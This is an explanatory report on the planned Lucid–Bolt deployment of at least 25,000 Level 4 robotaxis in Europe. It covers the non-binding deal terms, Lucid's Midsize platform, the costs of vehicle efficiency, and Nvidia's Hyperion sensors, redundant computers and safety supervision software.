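# The Lucid–Bolt robotaxi plan for Europe: vehicles, driving system and rollout schedule

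## What Lucid and Bolt agreed, and what they left open

Lucid, a US carmaker, and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced a plan on 17 September 2026 to put at least 25,000 self-driving electric cars into ride-hailing service in European cities. The cars do not exist yet. Lucid plans to build them on its Midsize platform, a new base for cheaper cars that is not yet on the market. The two companies expect the cars to use computers and sensors that follow a design by the chip company Nvidia. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), in *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身”* (2026), called the project the largest robotaxi deployment planned in Europe so far, if it goes ahead.

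### The three companies

Lucid Group, of Newark, California, makes luxury electric cars, including the Gravity, a large SUV. Its two biggest backers are Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the ride-hailing company Uber. They promised it another $750 million in April 2026, on the day Lucid named Silvio Napoli, former head of the Swiss lift maker Schindler, as its next chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Hires New CEO as PIF, Uber Commit Another $750 Million* (2026).

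Lucid needs the money, so it has good reason to publicise a large future customer before there is an order to report. Cailian Press reported that Lucid loses hundreds of thousands of dollars on every car it sells to a consumer. Its shares plunged in July 2026 on reports that the consultancy AlixPartners was helping it weigh bankruptcy or a move off the stock market. Lucid denied those reports, and Napoli said the consultants were helping with a turnaround plan. The company then announced $1.4 billion of cost cuts. Napoli has called the Bolt deal a very important step for Lucid financially, and Lucid's shares rose 5.5% before the market opened on the day the deal was announced.

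Markus Villig founded Bolt in Estonia in 2013. Its main business is an app through which people order rides from drivers, and it also runs other shared transport and employs couriers on similar terms. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*, an article for the electric-car news site Electrek, that Bolt has more than 200 million customers and 4.5 million drivers and couriers in over 850 cities. Bolt wants 100,000 self-driving vehicles on its platform by 2035, and had already made other deals towards that goal before the one with Lucid. Browning (2026), in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe*, listed a December 2025 deal with the carmaker Stellantis and a test programme in Luxembourg, announced in June 2026, that uses a Stellantis van and driving technology from the Chinese company Pony.ai.

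Nvidia designs the chips that run much of the world's AI, and it also sells computers and software for cars. As of September, its part in the plan was Hyperion, a reference design that carmakers can follow when choosing and arranging a car's computers and sensors. Only Lucid and Bolt signed the September document, but both had ties to Nvidia before they began working together. Lucid (2025) announced that it would put an Nvidia computer in its future midsize cars, aiming to sell self-driving cars to private owners, and Bolt made its own agreement to use Hyperion earlier in 2026.

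### What Level 4 means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself for a time, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within defined conditions without anyone ready to take over, so it must respond safely on its own if a sensor fails or the weather worsens, for example by pulling over and stopping. A Level 5 system would drive itself without limits on where or when.

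An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do the driving at Level 3 or above. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers without a driver.

In August 2026 Zagreb became the first city in Europe to offer fully driverless rides to the general public, Browning reported, through a programme involving Pony.ai and the Croatian developer Verne. Uber was also part of the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that the service's operational design domain covered the city's streets in dry weather and light rain. The cars could take a passenger across town with nobody at the wheel, but they could not drive to the coast. In heavy snow they would have to stay parked or find a safe place to stop, and they would still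 be Level 4 despite these limits.

Coverage of the Lucid–Bolt plan often uses the phrase "fully autonomous". *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, more precisely describes cars that should operate without intervention within defined conditions and areas. The usefulness of a 25,000-car fleet depends heavily on those conditions. A fleet that can serve an airport at night in the rain is a different business from one limited to quiet districts by day. Lucid and Bolt are unlikely to have settled the conditions by September, since they had named neither the cities nor the software.

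### The September announcement

In the subheading of its press release, Lucid (2026) wrote that Bolt "aims to deploy at least 25,000" self-driving Lucid vehicles across major European cities. The figure is therefore a minimum target, and Bolt could miss it without breaking a promise. Later coverage used firmer verbs. Reuters reported that Bolt "plans" to deploy the cars and dropped "at least", while Browning wrote that Bolt had "agreed to deploy" them and called the deal Bolt's largest commitment yet. "Aims" is the better guide to what Bolt committed to because it is the companies' own wording.

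The release itself is similarly inconsistent about Hyperion. In the subheading, the companies describe the cars as "powered by NVIDIA Hyperion", but further down, according to Cailian Press, they wrote only that they expected the platform to use it. The weaker statement is probably the accurate one, since a subheading has little room for qualifications. That would mean that in September Hyperion was the likely choice of hardware, but the partners were still free to change it.

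The companies were more definite about the platform and how they will develop the car. The robotaxis will use the Midsize platform, on which Lucid also plans to build its mass-market models. Lucid and Bolt are to develop the vehicle together from the product stage, while Lucid is still deciding what the car will be, instead of converting a finished consumer car. Starting early should let Bolt ask for features that are awkward to add later, such as sensor mountings, a backup braking system, or a cabin durable enough to carry passengers twelve hours a day. These are examples of what an operator might want, as the companies have not published a specification.

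The companies call the result an "ADS-ready" vehicle, which means the same as Level 4-ready: a car with the sensors, computers and backup systems that Level 4 needs, whether or not it has software approved to drive it. A headline about 25,000 robotaxis can obscure the difference between such a car and a driverless one. In September, Lucid and Bolt undertook to develop a car that could accept a driving system made by someone else. The release said the two companies would work with European regulators, policymakers and "technology partners", but did not name the partners.

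### Who does what

Lucid supplies the car and handles its part of the work through Lucid Technologies, a new division that brings together the company's AI, driver-assistance and self-driving projects.

Bolt has more responsibilities than Lucid. A dedicated unit, Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, will set the requirements for the vehicle, its software, its safety and the passenger experience. It will also build the support a driverless fleet needs. According to reports of the release, this includes fleet infrastructure, operating systems and partnerships with cities, which in practice must mean places to charge, clean and repair the cars and people to help when one gets stuck. Bolt also intends to own and run the fleet.

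Owning the cars would change Bolt's business. On a ride-hailing platform, drivers normally buy or rent their cars, insure them and bear the loss when they sit idle. If Bolt owns 25,000 robotaxis, it would take on those costs. The attraction is that it would also keep the driver's share of the fare. The wording is again "intends", which leaves room for other arrangements, such as a finance company that owns the cars and leases them to Bolt.

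Villig argues for this arrangement because self-driving in Europe "requires data, software, vehicles, and operations to work as one system". Bolt made a similar point earlier, when it joined PAVE Europe, a campaign for public understanding of self-driving vehicles, and said it aimed to build a complete self-driving service for Europe with technology companies and carmakers as partners. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since an operator that writes the requirements can make the car fit its depots, its app and its cities. But writing requirements for software is much less than writing the software, and using one company for the car, another for the computers and possibly a third for the driving creates many points where one company's work must fit another's. Someone must also be responsible for the whole system when it fails on the road. The September division of labour has Bolt define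 the safety requirements but does not settle who must prove that the finished car meets them.

### A memorandum of understanding, not an order

Lucid and Bolt signed a memorandum of understanding, according to Cailian Press, which added that neither company had disclosed financial terms or said when Bolt would begin ordering cars. In *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*, Holloway (2026) found no firm order in the pact.

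A memorandum of understanding is a written record of what two parties intend to do together. Companies tend to sign one before they have worked out the details, so that their engineers and lawyers can get started. It usually binds them on side matters, such as confidentiality, and leaves the main business to a later contract. Some memoranda do contain enforceable promises, and a court would decide this from the wording, not the title. But before anyone can enforce a promise to buy cars, it must state how many, to what specification, at what price and by when.

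A purchase contract supplies that content and also sets out what happens if one side fails to perform. If Bolt decided in a few years that 5,000 robotaxis were enough, Lucid could keep a deposit or claim damages for the rest under a contract for 25,000. Under an ordinary memorandum, it would have nothing to claim. Bolt would likewise get no compensation under such a memorandum if the Midsize cars came late or Lucid ran out of money.

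Lucid also has a robotaxi deal with Uber. In July 2025 Uber committed to 20,000 Gravity robotaxis, which would run on a driving system from the US company Nuro, and agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid. In April 2026 it raised what Just Auto called its purchase commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles and added $200 million, bringing its investment to $500 million. O'Melveny (2026), the law firm that advised Lucid on the expansion, gave the same figures. A purchase commitment can have conditions and exits, so the 35,000 cars are not certain either, but Uber has agreed to invest money in Lucid and Bolt has disclosed no financial commitment. Uber's vehicles include Midsize cars as well as the Gravity, so if Lucid cannot build enough of them at first, Uber's purchase commitment would presumably give it priority over Bolt, which has only a memorandum.

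The release has one more, weak sign of caution. Its Spanish version, which ran as Europa Press' *Lucid y Bolt se asocian para desarrollar e implementar movilidad autónoma* (2026), includes a notice about "declaraciones prospectivas", or forward-looking statements. US securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they label the forecasts and warn of the risks. Lucid routinely attaches such notices. Even in the release about Napoli taking up his post, it warned readers against relying unduly on its forward-looking statements and disclaimed any duty to update them. The notice would be there even if Bolt had ordered every car and paid in advance, so it doesn't show whether the deal is firm. The absence of an order is much better evidence that the deal is loose.

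The announcement included no start date for the service. Napoli said Lucid plans to release its first self-driving cars, built on the Midsize platform, in 2028 at the earliest. Bolt's passengers would also have to wait for the cars to reach Europe, for regulators to approve them and for the driving software to be adapted to local roads.

### What October added

In September, Lucid and Bolt named neither a supplier of driving software nor a first city. On 21 October, Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack to drive the cars and Madrid as the starting city, Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. The work planned for Madrid in 2027 is data collection, not passenger service.

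In the table, "agreed" marks what the companies announced without a qualifying verb. It does not mean that either could enforce it in court.

| Element | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Joint development of a Level 4-ready car | Agreed | From the product stage |
| Base of the car | Agreed | Lucid's Midsize platform |
| Requirements and operating infrastructure | Agreed | Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions |
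| Fleet size | Intended | At least 25,000 |
| Ownership and operation of the fleet | Intended | Bolt |
| Computers and sensors | Intended | Nvidia Hyperion, "expected" |
| Driving software | Unstated in September, agreed in October | Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack |
| First location | Unstated in September, intended since October | Madrid, data collection in 2027 |
| Firm order, price and payment | Unstated | |
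| Start of passenger service | Unstated | |

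## The car: Lucid's Midsize platform

Lucid and Bolt have not said which Lucid model Bolt will use. In September they agreed on the Midsize platform but did not name a model. Lambert noted that Bolt did not name one for Madrid either when it chose the city in October. On the same day, Nvidia mentioned only future Lucid models, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (凤凰网, 2026).

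A platform is the set of parts, such as motors, brakes and wiring, that several models can share beneath different bodies. Lucid and Bolt can therefore start on much of the engineering before they choose a body.

The cars in Madrid may not be Midsize cars, because Bolt plans to collect data there in 2027 and Lucid expects to start producing its first Midsize model only in the second half of that year. Bolt could use pre-production cars, or it could put the sensors on a Gravity, which Lucid already makes. A Gravity would be easier to obtain, but its cameras would sit at different heights and angles, so some of the data would be less useful for the later taxi.

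### The candidates

At its investor day in March, Lucid (2026) named two Midsize SUVs, the Cosmos and the Earth, and promised details of a third consumer model later. It also showed a two-seat robotaxi concept called Lunar. AutoGuide's *Lucid Confirms $50K Cosmos and Earth Mid-Sized SUVs* reports that, by Lucid's count, the two SUVs share about 95% of their components, so the choice between them is mostly about shape. Neither Lucid nor Bolt has explained how they will choose, and the following discussion of each car's merits as a taxi is inference.

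The Cosmos is the most likely candidate. Lucid will build it first, so the factory should have found and fixed many of its early faults by the time robotaxis go into production. Lucid also used the Cosmos's efficiency figure when it compared its future midsize robotaxi with rival vehicles in its investor-day slides, which hints at the same choice, as reported in Electrek's *Lucid takes aim at the Tesla Cybercab with Lunar*. EVKX's *Lucid Cosmos* gives a very low drag coefficient of 0.22, which helps on the motorway to an airport but hardly at all in city traffic. It also lists a 0 to 60 mph time of 3.5 seconds for the all-wheel-drive version, though a taxi doesn't need to accelerate that quickly.

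The case for the Earth depends on whether it has more room than the Cosmos, and reporters disagree about that. Ars Technica's *Lucid announces midsize EV platform, says profitability lies with SUVs* (2026) describes the Earth as the more spacious car. heise's *Lucid Motors announces robotaxi and new mid-size vehicles* describes the Cosmos as the roomy family car and the Earth as the one for younger, outdoorsy buyers. Lucid's own text mentions space only for the Cosmos, which supports heise's description. But EVKX calls the Earth boxier, and a boxy body usually holds more luggage for its length. If the Earth is roomier, it would suit families and airport trips, though it would probably use more energy on fast roads.

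Ars Technica guessed that the third model would be more of an off-roader. A high floor would make it awkward for older passengers, but Lucid has said too little about the car to judge it.

The Lunar is probably the least likely choice, even though it is a robotaxi concept, because Lucid said in March that it was not actively working on the car, heise reported. It has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, according to InsideEVs. Lucid moved the seats back to make room for a larger door opening and more than 42 inches (107 cm) of legroom, and is aiming for operating costs 40% below those of existing models, according to AutoGuide's *Lucid Lunar Is A Robotaxi Concept Built With Uber*. Most ride-hailing trips carry only one or two people, so a small, cheap car would suit a large part of the business. But a group of three would need another car, and if a Lunar's computer failed, depot staff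 could not drive it out of the way.

Bolt may also get something that is not on this list, such as a Cosmos with doors that close themselves and a different roof.

### How Lucid plans to make the platform cheap

Lucid wants Midsize prices to start below $50,000 for American consumers. That target does not cover Bolt's cars, which will need extra sensors and backup systems. Lucid plans to reach that price mainly by using smaller batteries, because it estimates that the battery makes up 30–40% of an electric car's cost. A car that uses less energy per kilometre can go as far on a smaller battery, which also weighs less and so saves a little more energy.

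The Midsize platform's Atlas drive unit turns battery power into motion at the wheels. The front and rear units have identical housings and mounts, so Lucid can make one design in large numbers instead of two. Atlas has 30% fewer parts than the Zeus units in the Gravity, according to AutoConnectedCar's *The Next Chapter of Lucid Motors Smart Ranging* (2026), and weighs 23% less, according to Briefly's *Lucid Cosmos And Earth* (2026). Lucid's chief engineer Zach Walker claims that it delivers 40% more power for its size or weight than its closest competitors. The parts count probably matters more to a taxi operator, since a simpler unit should be cheaper to replace and has fewer parts that can break.

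Lucid expects the Cosmos to travel up to 4.5 miles on a kilowatt-hour (kWh), and about 300 miles (480 km) on a 69 kWh battery. WardsAuto reported that the battery will use a cell-to-pack design, which omits the modules that manufacturers usually group cells into. This saves space and weight, but it can make repairs harder, because a workshop has no module to swap when a few cells fail. Ease of repair matters more to taxi operators than to private owners, because taxi operators wear batteries out sooner.

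The electrical system runs at 800 volts, twice the more common 400. The higher voltage halves the current needed for the same power, so the cables can be thinner and less energy turns into heat. It also helps with fast charging, and Lucid expects the car to regain 200 miles of range in 14 minutes.

Lucid has also simplified the body. For example, it has left out the usual mouldings along the base of the door windows, which saves parts and assembly time.

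Lucid said that giving a comparable car the same range would cost Chinese manufacturers $2,000 more, German ones $1,500 more and American ones $500 more. Marc Winterhoff, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the parts of a Cosmos would cost less than those of an unnamed Chinese competitor's car, according to Territorial Imperatives' *Lucid Aims for Profits from “Radical Efficiency”* (2026). These are forecasts from a company trying to attract investors, about a car it had not begun to produce. The range, efficiency and charging figures are also internal projections that certified tests have not confirmed, as Potter noted in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser*. Lucid's existing cars are efficient, which makes the energy figures more believable than the cost figures.

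### What efficiency is worth to a taxi operator

Suppose a robotaxi drives 80,000 km a year, or about 220 km a day. Suppose also that Bolt pays €0.30 per kWh at its depots and that charging wastes a tenth of the electricity. At 4.5 miles per kWh, a Cosmos uses 13.8 kWh per 100 km, so the electricity for each kilometre costs

0.138 kWh ÷ 0.9 × €0.30 = €0.046.

Over the year that comes to about €3,680. The table repeats the calculation for the other vehicles in Lucid's comparison, using the efficiency figures that Electrek reported from the slides. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has chosen the Jaguar and the Zeekr for its fleet.

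| Car | Miles per kWh | kWh per 100 km | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Cosmos (projected) | 4.5 | 13.8 | €3,680 |
| Lucid Gravity | 3.6 | 17.3 | €4,600 |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 3.4 | 18.3 | €4,870 |
| Zeekr RT | 2.7 | 23.0 | €6,140 |
| Jaguar I-Pace | 2.5 | 24.9 | €6,630 |

On these assumptions, a Cosmos saves about €1,200 a year compared with the Ioniq 5, or €6,000 over five years. Across 25,000 cars, the saving would be about €30 million a year. This is useful but small compared with the cost of employing a driver, and it will not determine whether the service makes money.

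The self-driving equipment also reduces the Cosmos's relative efficiency advantage. Its computers and sensors draw power whether or not the car is moving. If they and their cooling draw 1 kW and the taxi averages 20 km/h in city traffic, they add 5 kWh per 100 km. The Cosmos then uses 18.8 kWh per 100 km and the Ioniq 5 uses 23.3, so the Cosmos's advantage falls from 24% to 19%, though the saving in euros is unchanged. A working day would take about 41 kWh from the 69 kWh battery, so one overnight charge should be enough in mild weather. Heating the cabin in winter would use some of the remaining charge.

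Lucid also told investors that its midsize robotaxi would cost 34% less to operate than midsize South Korean models. If the comparison was with the Ioniq 5, better efficiency would save at most 24%, even if electricity were the only operating cost. The rest would have to come from other savings, such as cheaper maintenance.

### Turning a consumer car into a Level 4-ready one

In a consumer car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering or brake booster fails, the driver can still steer or brake by using more force. A robotaxi has no driver and covers 14 metres every second at 50 km/h, so a backup system has to take over almost at once and bring the car to a safe stop.

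Engineers commonly use a steering motor with two separate sets of windings, each with its own controller. If one half fails, the other still provides enough force to steer the car to the side of the road. The brakes need a second unit that can build pressure without the first. Both systems need two fully separate electrical supplies, because two brake units that draw power through the same fuse would both lose power if it blew.

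Electrek reported that Lucid's midsize robotaxi will have safety backups for core vehicle operations and for autonomous driving. Lucid has not published the details Bolt's engineers would need, such as how much braking force remains after a failure. Stellantis, Bolt's other carmaker partner, similarly builds sensors, computers and duplicate components into the platforms it offers for self-driving, according to Tarantas News' *Stellantis and Bolt partner on Level 4 autonomous fleets in Europe*.

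A robotaxi's computer needs the exact direction of each sensor to locate objects around the car. If a minor bump knocks a sensor half a degree out of line, the computer will misplace an object 100 metres away by almost 90 cm, enough to put a cyclist on the wrong side of a lane marking. The mounts therefore have to be stiff, and the car has to detect when a sensor has moved. Dirt is a more common problem, and mud on a lens may block a camera's view completely. Robotaxis need water jets, air nozzles or heated covers for their sensors, and a washer tank that depot staff keep full.

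All this equipment needs wiring, and the backup circuits should take different routes through the car from the main ones so that one collision does not cut both. The Midsize platform should make this easier because it has a zonal architecture, in which a local controller handles most of the devices in its part of the car. A new sensor can then connect to the nearest controller instead of needing its own cable across the whole vehicle. The computers also give off heat whenever they run, so a robotaxi waiting for a passenger in Madrid in August has to cool both its computers and its cabin with no airflow from driving.

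Bolt's early start matters because these parts are harder to add to a finished car. The space for a second brake unit may already be taken, and a heavy sensor module added to the roof changes how the car behaves in a crash. Lucid may have planned for some of this anyway, since a private car that drives itself while its owner sleeps needs backup brakes as much as a taxi does. Its 2025 plan for self-driving private cars included two Nvidia computers plus cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), according to Telematics Wire's *Lucid and NVIDIA partner to bring consumer-level “Eyes-Off” level 4 EV autonomy* (2025).

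### The Gravity robotaxi

Lucid has already done this kind of conversion once. In January, Lucid (2026) showed the version of the Gravity that it had developed with Uber and Nuro, which supplies the driving system. Cameras, radars and solid-state lidars, which have no spinning parts, cover the full circle around the car. Some are in the bodywork and the rest are in a low roof module that the companies call a halo. The car's Nvidia computer is from the same family that Bolt's cars should use.

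Much of the passenger equipment does jobs a driver would otherwise do. Lights on the halo display the rider's initials, so riders can find their car in a queue. Screens inside show what the car has detected and the path it plans to take, and passengers can use them to contact support or ask the car to pull over. The Gravity carries up to six passengers, but a midsize car may carry fewer.

Lucid planned to build the robotaxi and install its sensors at the company's Arizona factory, with production due to start later in 2026 after final validation. Installing the sensors there, rather than sending finished cars to a specialist workshop, lets workers lay the cables before the interior trim goes in and align every car's sensors on the same equipment. Consistent alignment is important for a fleet of thousands because a driving system developed with sensors in one position may perform worse with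 them in another.

Nuro began testing engineering prototypes on public roads in December 2025, with human supervisors aboard. By the investor day in March, Lucid had delivered about 80 robotaxis for Uber's testing, Territorial Imperatives reported. The Gravity is good evidence that Lucid can adapt one of its own cars for a Level 4 system. It is weaker evidence for Bolt's car, which will use a different platform and another company's driving software. Lucid will have to design and test the backup systems again for the Midsize platform, though its engineers will know which problems arose with the Gravity.

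### The Cosmos delay

When Lucid presented the Cosmos in March, it planned to start production in late 2026, but in August it postponed production until 2027. *Lucid Delays Its Sub-$50K Cosmos As Part Of Sweeping Reset* (Carscoops, 2026) described the delay as part of a wider reorganisation of the company, and *Lucid's Cosmos Delayed Until Next Year* (Kalmowitz, 2026) linked it to a second-quarter loss of $1 billion. Both accounts suggest that Lucid was short of money, and neither points to a particular fault in the car. However, Lucid still had engineering to finish, and it told investors in November that testing and validation had continued through the third quarter.

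According to Potter, Napoli said on the same call that production was due in the second half of 2027. Pilot production, in which a carmaker builds a few cars to test its parts and assembly process, had entered its final phase. In the first quarter of 2027, Lucid plans to announce dates for the car's unveiling and production. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's $50,000 Cosmos spotted testing in California after 2027 delay* that a camouflaged prototype had been seen on Highway 101 in California.

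Lucid has factories in Arizona and Saudi Arabia, and before the delay it had planned to start Midsize production at the Saudi one. Bolt's cars would therefore reach Europe by ship. New production lines are usually slow at first, and Lucid would probably get the consumer car right before adding a robotaxi version with extra brakes, wiring and sensors. Another delay to the Cosmos would therefore probably delay Bolt's car too.

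### Lucid's own timetable for Level 4

In March Lucid also gave investors a timetable for automation in the cars it sells to private buyers. It planned to offer hands-free driving on highways in 2026 and extend it to cities in 2027, Electrek reported. Drivers would still have to watch the road, so both steps are Level 2. Eyes-off driving, which normally means Level 3, would follow by the end of 2028, and Level 4 in 2029.

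A driverless taxi could arrive before a private car with the same ability because the taxi's job is easier in several ways. A private owner expects the car to work on holiday in another country, but Bolt can start with a few districts that it has mapped and tested, and keep its cars at the depot when it snows. Its staff can clean and realign the sensors every night, while a private owner might ignore a warning light for a month. Staff in a control room can also help a car that is stuck behind a badly parked lorry. Bolt can justify expensive sensors because each car saves a driver's pay, whereas a private buyer has to pay for them up front.

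Lucid's own plans put robotaxis ahead of self-driving consumer cars. It expected the Gravity robotaxi to start carrying passengers in 2026, three years before Level 4 was due in its consumer cars. Napoli's earliest date for the first self-driving Midsize cars, 2028, is also before the consumer date.

However, Lucid's consumer roadmap and Bolt's robotaxi programme now both depend on Nvidia's driving software. If the 2029 date reflects how long Lucid thinks that software needs, a smaller service area will shorten Bolt's wait but probably not eliminate it.

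## The computers and sensors: Nvidia Hyperion

Hyperion, called DRIVE Hyperion in earlier documents, is Nvidia's reference design for carmakers to build into their own vehicles. Nvidia chooses the sensors, the computers and the basic software that runs on them, and tests that they work together. A carmaker that follows the design does not have to find and qualify every camera and radar itself.

Hyperion supplies sensor data and computing power, while separate software drives the car. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* explained that carmakers can pair it with Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack or their own code. They can also buy driving software from another company. Nissan is using software from the British company Wayve, and the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast is working with Autobrains, another driving-software developer.

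Nvidia has not always clearly distinguished Hyperion from its driving software. In June, Nvidia (2026) listed that software among the things Hyperion combines. Its current product page, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*, calls Hyperion a "sensor and compute platform" and treats the Alpamayo Stack as a separate product. This narrower meaning fits Bolt's case better, since Bolt adopted Hyperion months before it chose a driving system.

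### The sensors

Hyperion 10 is the newest generation with a published specification. Nvidia lists 36 sensors for measuring the car's surroundings, plus four cameras in the cabin and a set of microphones outside.

| Sensor | Number | What it measures | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14 | Colour, shape, signs and signals | Glare, darkness, dirt; no direct measure of distance |
| Radar | 9 | Distance and closing speed | Fine detail; weak echoes beside strong ones |
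| Lidar | 1 | Distance and three-dimensional shape | Fog, heavy rain and spray; no colour |
| Ultrasonic | 12 | Distance to objects within a few metres | Anything far away or fast |

Only the cameras can tell a red light from a green one or read a sign. However, a single image does not record distance, and a small car nearby can cover as many pixels as a large van further away. The software has to estimate distance from overlapping views, movement between frames, or the usual size of objects.

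A radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Movement towards or away from the car changes the frequency of the echo, so the radar can measure closing speed directly. It works about as well in fog or at night as on a clear day. But its picture is coarse, so the echo of a pedestrian beside a parked van can disappear into the van's much stronger echo.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected pulses of laser light. A pulse takes about 0.67 microseconds to reach an object 100 metres away and return, and many thousands of pulses build up an accurate outline of the object. Water droplets scatter the light, and a dark surface may reflect too little of it. Hyperion 10 has only one lidar, which probably faces forward, where the car needs to see farthest, leaving the other directions to cameras and radar. Lucid's Gravity robotaxi, built for another driving system, already exceeds this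 reference set, with lidars covering the full circle. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, describes the sensor set as one that carmakers can "adopt or adapt".

The ultrasonic sensors emit pulses of sound and are useful mainly at parking speed, for example to detect a low bollard by the bumper before the taxi pulls away. Microphones can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Cabin cameras can help staff check whether a passenger has left a bag behind.

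The computers combine all these readings, a process called sensor fusion. Nvidia's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the result as a 360-degree view in real time. Suppose a cyclist approaches from a side street on a wet night. The camera image shows a small light among reflections, and the radar detects something 30 metres away closing at 5 metres per second. The computers need both readings to infer that a bicycle will reach the junction in six seconds.

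Sensor fusion works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. Spray from a lorry can degrade the cameras and lidar together, so the car has to rely mostly on radar, which cannot read lane markings. The car should then slow down or stop. Some weather limits in the operational design domain will therefore come from the sensors, and better driving software can only partly relax them.

### From the sensors to the wheels

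Hyperion 10 has two DRIVE AGX Thor computers, each a system-on-a-chip that puts several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon. Nvidia rates each Thor at up to 1,000 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. These figures describe the same chip at two levels of precision, so they don't add up to a total, even though the specification puts a plus sign between them. Real software seldom reaches these maximum rates.

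Hyperion 8 had two older Orin chips that together could perform about 508 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the new pair is roughly four times as fast. Nvidia offered Hyperion 8 for automation up to Level 3 and offers Hyperion 10 for Level 4. Besides a faster computer, a car also needs the backups and the software to reach Level 4.

The computers use much of this power to process images. If each outside camera took 30 eight-megapixel pictures a second, the 14 of them would produce about 3.4 billion pixels a second. The computers must first align the data in time, because at 50 km/h a 50-millisecond error shifts an object by 70 cm. The driving software then identifies what is around the car, predicts how it will move and plans a path for the next few seconds. Finally, the computers turn that path into commands for steering, braking and power, which the car's own controllers carry out.

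The delay between a sensor reading and a command matters as much as raw computing speed. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia designed one of its driving models for Thor to run ten times a second. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.4 metres between updates. The steering and brake controllers would normally run much faster and keep the car on the latest path between updates.

Bosch, Magna, ZF and others are building in-car control units based on Nvidia's Hyperion, and sensor makers are qualifying their products for it, according to eeNews Europe, an electronics news site. Lucid could therefore have several suppliers to choose from for the control unit and the cameras, but only Nvidia for the chip.

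### If one computer fails at 50 km/h

Nvidia has not published how one Thor takes over from the other, so this example illustrates how such a system can work. A taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. Computer A is driving, and computer B is running a simpler version of the driving software in the background, when A stops working.

The two computers exchange short messages many times a second to confirm that they are running. If B receives no message for 0.1 seconds, it treats A as failed. By then the car has moved 1.4 metres, with the steering and brake controllers following the last path they received. B needs another 0.2 seconds to take control, by which time the car has moved 4.2 metres in total.

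B should not finish the trip, because a second failure would leave no computer to drive. It brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and the car stops about seven seconds and 48 metres later. If the kerb is free within that distance, B steers towards it. Otherwise it stops in the lane with the hazard lights on, which is worse for the traffic behind but usually better than continuing. If a pedestrian steps out, B can brake at 6 metres per second squared and stop in 16 metres. After stopping, it alerts the control room. Engineers call this final state a minimal risk condition, meaning that the car has stopped and the danger is reduced as far as possible.

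All of this depends on B having its own power and enough working sensors. If the front cameras were wired only to A, B would have to stop the car without those cameras.

Nvidia puts the two Thors on a single board, which probably saves space and speeds up the link between them. But a cracked board, a coolant leak or a fault in any shared power circuit could disable both at once. A common remedy is a small third controller elsewhere in the car that can brake along the last safe path. Neither Nvidia nor Lucid has disclosed whether Bolt's cars will have one. A second identical chip protects well against a part wearing out, but poorly against an error in the chip's design or in code that both chips run.

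Nvidia describes this hardware's safety in terms of ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in car electronics, whose strictest grade is ASIL D. The Hyperion 10 specification calls the platform "ASIL-D capable", while the current product page says the redundant equipment meets all ASIL D requirements. "Capable" is the safer word to rely on, because even if a computer is suitable for an ASIL D system, the carmaker still has to show that the whole car, including its wiring and brakes, reaches that grade.

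Even ASIL D allows for occasional dangerous failures in a fleet this large. For random hardware faults, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for each safety goal, such as avoiding a loss of braking. A taxi that covers 80,000 km a year at an average of 20 km/h runs for 4,000 hours, so 25,000 taxis would run for 100 million hours a year. If the cars only just met the target, the fleet would average about one such failure a year for each goal. This would be a good record. Software misjudgements are likely to be a much more common cause of accidents, and ISO 26262 does not cover them when the equipment is working as designed.

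Outside assessors have examined Nvidia's chip, operating system, sensor architecture and application software for "level 2+", according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Platform Achieves Critical Automotive Safety and Cybersecurity Milestones* (2025). At that level a driver still watches the road, so the assessments are much stronger evidence for the components than for driverless operation.

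### DriveOS and Halos OS

DriveOS is the operating system on the Thor computers. Like a laptop's operating system, it divides processor time and memory among programs, but in a car it also has to guarantee that the important programs get theirs on time. If the program that draws the passenger's map crashes or starts using too much memory, DriveOS should keep the problem from affecting other programs, so that a brake command still goes out within a few milliseconds.

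Halos OS, which Nvidia (2026) described in March, adds supervision through a three-layer system built on DriveOS. Safety middleware sits above the operating system, where it passes data between programs and can check that the data arrives complete and on time. The top layer contains safety applications, including active-safety functions, a category that includes automatic emergency braking. Nvidia calls these functions "NCAP five-star", after the programmes that give new cars their safety ratings. Those programmes rate whole cars, so the label presumably means the software should help a car earn five stars.

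The top layer is meant to limit what an AI driver can do. If the driving software mistakes a white trailer for open sky and plans a path straight ahead, a simpler program uses radar and lidar distances to calculate that the car will hit something in two seconds, and applies the brakes. Engineers can test such a program more thoroughly than a large AI model because it has one narrow job and follows fixed rules.

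But the supervisor also has limits. It uses the same sensors, so it will miss an object that none of them detects. If it is too sensitive, the taxi will brake hard for a plastic bag, and a car behind may hit the taxi. It can also do little about a bad plan that doesn't involve an imminent collision, such as stopping on a tram line.

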